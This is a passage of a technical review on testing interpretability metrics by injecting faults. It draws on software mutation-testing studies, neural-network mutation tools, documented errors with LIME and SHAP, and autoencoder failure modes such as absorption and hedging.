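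The way an explanation is used can determine which changes to it count as faults. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved one, dividing the difference in score among the factors with a method related to SHAP, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this ranks possible notices exactly as a weighted form of faithfulness correlation would. For a notice with four reasons, noise that leaves the same four factors at the top is harmless even if it badly distorts the attributions, while replacing the largest factor with a trivial one is a fault even if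 every other number stays the same.

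## Whether injected faults stand in for real ones

Testers shuffle an autoencoder's decoder or put an attribution curve's values in random order because these faults are easy to inject and almost certain to do harm. People who rely on a metric also need to know whether it would detect mistakes made by accident. No study appears to have measured this for interpretability metrics, but software engineers have compared artificial and real bugs since at least 1996, and a few recent studies do the same for neural networks.

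### Mutants and real bugs in ordinary programs

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 bugs from five Java programs. The researchers started with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept the bugs they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed by one test, which exposed the bug. They then generated 230,000 mutants of the corrected programs and checked whether the suite with the extra test also detected more mutants.

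For 73% of the bugs, the extra tests killed additional mutants, partly because some of these tests ran code that no other test had reached. The 222 extra tests that reached new code killed 28 additional mutants on average, and 94% of them killed at least one. The other 258 killed only 2 on average, and 41% of them killed none.

The team then reviewed the 95 bugs whose extra tests killed no further mutants. Better mutation operators could imitate 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. For the other 63, the team found no suitable operator. In 37 of those cases the algorithm itself was wrong, and the developers had to change or rewrite it.

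Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that suite size could produce this correlation, because larger suites kill more mutants and detect more real bugs. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of exposing a bug and, independently, a 5% chance of killing any given mutant. A suite of 10 tests exposes the bug 10% of the time and kills 40% of the mutants, while a suite of 100 exposes it 63% of the time and kills 99%. Across suites of different sizes, the two rates rise together, even though exposing the bug and killing a mutant are independent for any single test.

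To remove the effect of test suite size, Papadakis and colleagues drew 10,000 test suites of each size for real bugs in C and Java programs. Correlations between mutation score and bug detection were mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when sizes varied, and between about 0.05 and 0.20 when all suites had the same size. They attribute the weak link to irrelevant mutants. For about half of the bugs, at least one mutant behaved almost identically to the bug, with a similarity of 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5.

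Among test suites of equal size, the top tenth by mutation score still detected bugs more often than the average suite, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. These averages exclude 93 of 231 Java bugs and 9 of 68 C bugs, for which the gain was not statistically significant.

The amount of data behind a metric's score plays the same role as the size of a test suite in software. Scoring 1,000 latents instead of 100 reduces noise, so the same metric will detect more faults, both injected and real. A study of whether a high mutation score predicts the detection of real errors should therefore compare metrics at equal sample sizes. The software results also suggest that a few well-chosen faults are more useful than a long list, and that the faults a metric misses are more informative than its overall mutation score.

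### Neural-network faults drawn from real ones

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, tried to make artificial faults realistic by basing them on three published studies of bugs in deep-learning programs. The studies drew on Stack Overflow posts, GitHub issues and interviews. Two of the researchers briefly described each bug and proposed a mutation to imitate it. On the interview material, they initially agreed on 42 of 49 items. They dropped every bug that crashes the program, because any test would expose it. This left 35 mutation operators, of which the tool implements 24, including wrong labels, a learning rate that is too low and a changed loss function.

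Silent bugs are also the ones that matter for interpretability. According to *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, more than a third of attention-specific bugs have silent or latent symptoms, about twice the rate in traditional networks.

Basing faults on real bugs doesn't guarantee that they behave like real bugs. Humbatova and colleagues evaluated DeepCrime in a different way, by checking whether its mutation score falls when the test set gets worse. Kim and colleagues express this as a sensitivity:

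$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{MS_{\text{strong}} - MS_{\text{weak}}}{MS_{\text{strong}}}$$

$MS$ is the mutation score, and the weak test set contains only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. DeepCrime scored higher on this measure than an older tool that damages trained weights. Kim and colleagues' own tool also damages trained weights, and its operators don't imitate documented bugs, but its sensitivity was 25 percentage points higher than DeepCrime's. So unrealistic faults can still be good at separating strong tests from weak ones.

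Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, measured realism directly. (They describe the sensitivity of Kim and colleagues' tool as slightly lower than DeepCrime's, contrary to that study's own summary.) They took real bugs and their fixes from four public collections, mutated the fixed versions and trained every version several times. If $M$ is the set of test inputs on which a mutant fails and $F$ the set on which the real bug causes failures, the two measures are in essence

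$$\text{coupling} = \frac{|M \cap F|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{|M \cap F|}{|M \cup F|}$$

The study replaces these yes-or-no sets with the probability of failure on each input, because retraining changes which inputs fail. With plain sets, suppose a mutant fails on 20 inputs and the real bug causes failures on 50, with 15 inputs in common. The coupling is 0.75, so most inputs that expose the mutant also expose the bug. The similarity is only 15/55 ≈ 0.27, because the bug also affects 35 inputs that the mutant doesn't.

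Mutations made before training scored significantly higher on both measures than those made to trained networks, and this held across individual operators. If this carries over to autoencoders, faults in the data or training settings will be more realistic than a shuffled decoder, but they also take far more compute. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each autoencoder. At that rate, training 20 intact autoencoders and 20 with each of ten faults would take about 2,640 GPU-hours.

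The result may not fully apply to interpretability pipelines. A classifier is almost finished once training ends, but an interpretability pipeline still has to load the weights, match activations to tokens, and compute and label scores. People can make mistakes at each of these steps, and a tester can imitate those mistakes without retraining anything.

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that DeepCrime changes one thing at a time, while the bugs in public collections can involve several changes at once. Testing faults separately can be misleading because they may interact. In the worked example with two features, swapping the decoder directions reduced explained variance from 1 to −0.82. Swapping the encoder directions as well would bring it back to 1, because the two errors together only reorder the latents.

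Some direct evidence suggests that success in detecting artificial faults carries over to real ones. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023) used DeepCrime to produce faulty networks for a debugging tool, and reports a correlation between detecting those faults and detecting real ones from GitHub and Stack Overflow. Larger tests are difficult because few real bugs can be reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the deep-learning bugs they found on those two sites.

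### Real errors in interpretability software

Selbæk and Hammer recorded two errors they made while using standard attribution libraries. One involved LIME, whose reference implementation stores two copies of each local model's coefficients when it explains a regression model, one with the correct signs and one with the signs reversed for display. The obvious key returns the reversed copy. Every feature that raises the prediction then appears to lower it, and the $R^2$ of predictions rebuilt from the explanation changes from positive to negative. To prevent a repeat, Selbæk and Hammer added an automatic test that explains a model known to increase with one feature and checks that the coefficient is positive.

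The second error concerns units. For a scikit-learn tree classifier, TreeSHAP divides the predicted probability among the features, but a researcher may assume that it divides the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the prediction is 0.9 and the baseline is 0.5, the attributions add up to 0.4, whereas on the log-odds scale they should add up to 2.2. Comparing the total with the model's output exposes the error. Faithfulness correlation might not, because it is unaffected by scale and the log-odds are almost proportional to $p - 0.5$ when $p$ is between about 0.2 and 0.8.

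Selbæk and Hammer also describe a flawed metric. A researcher might test a SHAP explanation by using the total attributions of nearby points to predict the model's output at a new point. But SHAP's attributions for a point always add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction, so an invented explanation with the same totals would get the same score. A tester who moved attribution from one feature to another would have seen that the score didn't change.

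Errors in data handling and training have made some scores worse and others better. Yen's duplicated start token reduced a probe's performance to near chance. Other probes scored nearly perfectly, even in control conditions, because the training and test sets contained identical activation vectors. Dead latents probably improved the absorption score of ReLU autoencoders.

The documented errors are a biased sample, since people find an error only if something looks wrong. A negative $R^2$ or a perfect score on a meaningless control is hard to overlook. An error that left every score plausible would probably still be in the code. A metric that detects all the documented errors may therefore do worse on undocumented ones.

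The issue trackers of libraries that train autoencoders, cache activations or compute attributions would be a good source of further cases. A tester could follow Just and colleagues by running a pipeline just before and just after a bug fix and checking whether the metric prefers the fixed version. Activation caches deserve particular attention because reconstruction can miss their faults. If the stored activations are one token out of step with the text, an autoencoder trained on them will reconstruct them just as well, because training never uses the text. Its latents would then seem to fire on the wrong words, which should lower the automated interpretability score.

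### Failures that training produces by itself

Some failures, such as feature absorption, feature hedging and a wrongly chosen L0, involve no coding error and result from training that works as designed. They resemble the 37 Java bugs in which the algorithm was wrong, which were the largest group that simple mutations could not imitate.

Korznikov and colleagues list absorption and hedging as known ways for autoencoders to learn corrupted features. Absorption leaves reconstruction perfect and improves sparsity, as calculated earlier. Hedging can improve reconstruction. It occurs when an autoencoder has too few latents, so the latent for one feature also takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

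The two-feature example shows why. Of the inputs, 60% are empty, 30% are $p$ and 10% are $p + c$. Suppose the autoencoder has only one latent, which writes the direction $d = \cos\theta\,p + \sin\theta\,c$ and has the best possible encoder for it, $z = \text{ReLU}(d \cdot x)$. The average squared error is

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$, the latent writes the correct direction $p$, with an error of 0.1 and an explained variance of 0.70. The error reaches its minimum of 0.070 at about 17 degrees, where $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, and explained variance rises to 0.79. Training to reduce the error would therefore turn the latent away from the true feature. L0 stays at 0.4, L1 rises from 0.40 to 0.41, and parent F1 stays at 1 because the latent still fires on exactly the inputs that contain $p$. Someone who used this latent to edit a model would add some of the feature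 "short" whenever they meant to add only "starts with S".

Setting L0 too low has a similar effect, as the experiment with 50 known features showed.

| Failure | Evidence | Reconstruction | L0 | Checks on the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Proof; training on synthetic and real activations | Unchanged | Improves | Parent F1 falls under full absorption, but not always under partial absorption |
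| Hedging | Calculation above | Improves | Unchanged | Parent F1 is unchanged; comparison with the true direction exposes it |
| L0 set too low | Training on 50 known features | Better than a correct dictionary at the same L0 | Fixed by the researcher | Comparison with the true directions exposes it |

A list of faults without these three would make explained variance look more reliable than it is, because it easily detects shuffled decoders and random weights. Two of the three, hedging and absorption, are easy to imitate without retraining. To imitate hedging, a tester could add a small part of one latent's decoder direction to a correlated latent's, then silence the first latent. To imitate absorption, the tester could alter a general latent and a more specific one, as in the worked example.

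### What the published checks cover

The next table summarises the main published checks on interpretability metrics, including some whose original purpose was to test methods.

| Study | What it changes | Milder versions? | Harmless changes? | Right answer known? | Largest target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Freezes the decoder or encoder at or near random values | For the decoder | No | Only in synthetic data | Llama-3-8B |
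| Chanin | Shuffles the decoder, randomises weights, shortens training | For training length | No | Only in synthetic data | Gemma-2-2B |
| Gupte and colleagues | Removes 25–50% of the target model's weights | Yes | No | No | Gemma-2-9B |
| Heap and colleagues | Randomises the target model; also shrinks the dictionary or shortens training | Partly | No | No | Pythia-6.9B |
| Klotz and colleagues | Uses an untrained autoencoder or random activations | No | No | Human labels | Image models |
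| Oikarinen and colleagues | Deletes or adds concept labels | Partly | One, a constant added to activations | For simulated and output neurons | Vision and language models |
| Chen | Swaps descriptions between latents or neurons | No | No | No | GPT-2 XL |
| *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* | Rewords descriptions | – | Yes | No | Apertus-8B |
| Hewitt and Liang | Replaces labels with consistent random ones; uses untrained layers | No | No | Human labels | ELMo |
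| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Randomises the target model | No | No | Human labels or known coordinates | Pythia-160M |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Removes cues from test data or sets them against the truth | No | No | Checked facts | Llama 3.3 70B |
| *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* | Disturbs images or the target model's weights | Two levels | Small disturbances | No | Image classifiers |
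| Selbæk and Hammer | Adds noise to curves or permutes them | Yes | No | Only which copy is worse | Tabular models |

Many of these studies replace a whole component with something random, so it is unclear whether the metrics would also detect a small mistake. Only three include anything like a harmless change, so the false-alarm rate is unknown for most metrics. None of the studies deliberately combines faults, except by randomising everything at once. The largest target model used to check autoencoder metrics has 9 billion parameters. The test on the 70-billion-parameter model changed the evaluation data but not the probes.

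None of the studies in the table injects a reversed sign, a confusion between probabilities and log-odds, a duplicated start token, or activations misaligned with their text. None inserts absorption or hedging into a real model's autoencoder at a chosen strength. Most of these faults take a few lines of code to create.

The lack of known right answers is harder to fix, but researchers can create ground truth in real data as well as synthetic data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) did this with photographs of birds. They took two similar species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image that had been given one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. Any classifier that does much better than 50% must be using the alteration,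 so a correct attribution should fall almost entirely on the region where the alteration can appear.

Of 100 classifiers trained this way, 70 were more than 95% accurate. None of five attribution methods consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the right region. The best, SHAP, placed 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image. Zhou and colleagues were testing methods, but the same classifiers would be useful for testing metrics, because a tester could move attribution from the watermark to the bird and know the result is wrong.

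The random labels are essential to this design. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* used pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched the animal, and treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been right.

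### Tuning metrics to the list of faults

Once a list of faults is public, researchers can design metrics that detect everything on it. One such metric might be the average cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the two-feature example, it is 1 for the correct dictionary, 0 for the swapped decoder and 0.71 under absorption. It detects both of these serious faults and raises no false alarm when the latents are reordered or rescaled. But an untrained autoencoder whose decoder directions are copies of its random encoder directions also scores 1. The metric measures whether the encoder and decoder match, and they can match without representing anything in the target model.

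A tester can guard against this by holding some faults back while developing the metric. Riccio and colleagues did this with test sets for neural networks. They generated new inputs to kill all but one of a group of DeepCrime mutants, then ran the enlarged test set on the mutant they had left out. It killed that mutant 82% of the time on average, so improvements aimed at known faults carried over to others.

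That figure is probably too optimistic for interpretability. All the mutants came from one tool, so the left-out fault may have resembled the rest, and the experiments covered only handwritten digits and gaze direction. A stricter test would hold back whole kinds of fault. If the public list includes decoder noise, holding back a different amount of noise would prove little, but holding back absorption or a copied random encoder would test something new.

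A held-back fault also stops being useful once developers have seen their metric's result on it and adjusted the metric to it. The list's maintainers would have to keep adding faults. Newly discovered bugs are the best candidates because nobody chose them with a particular metric in mind.
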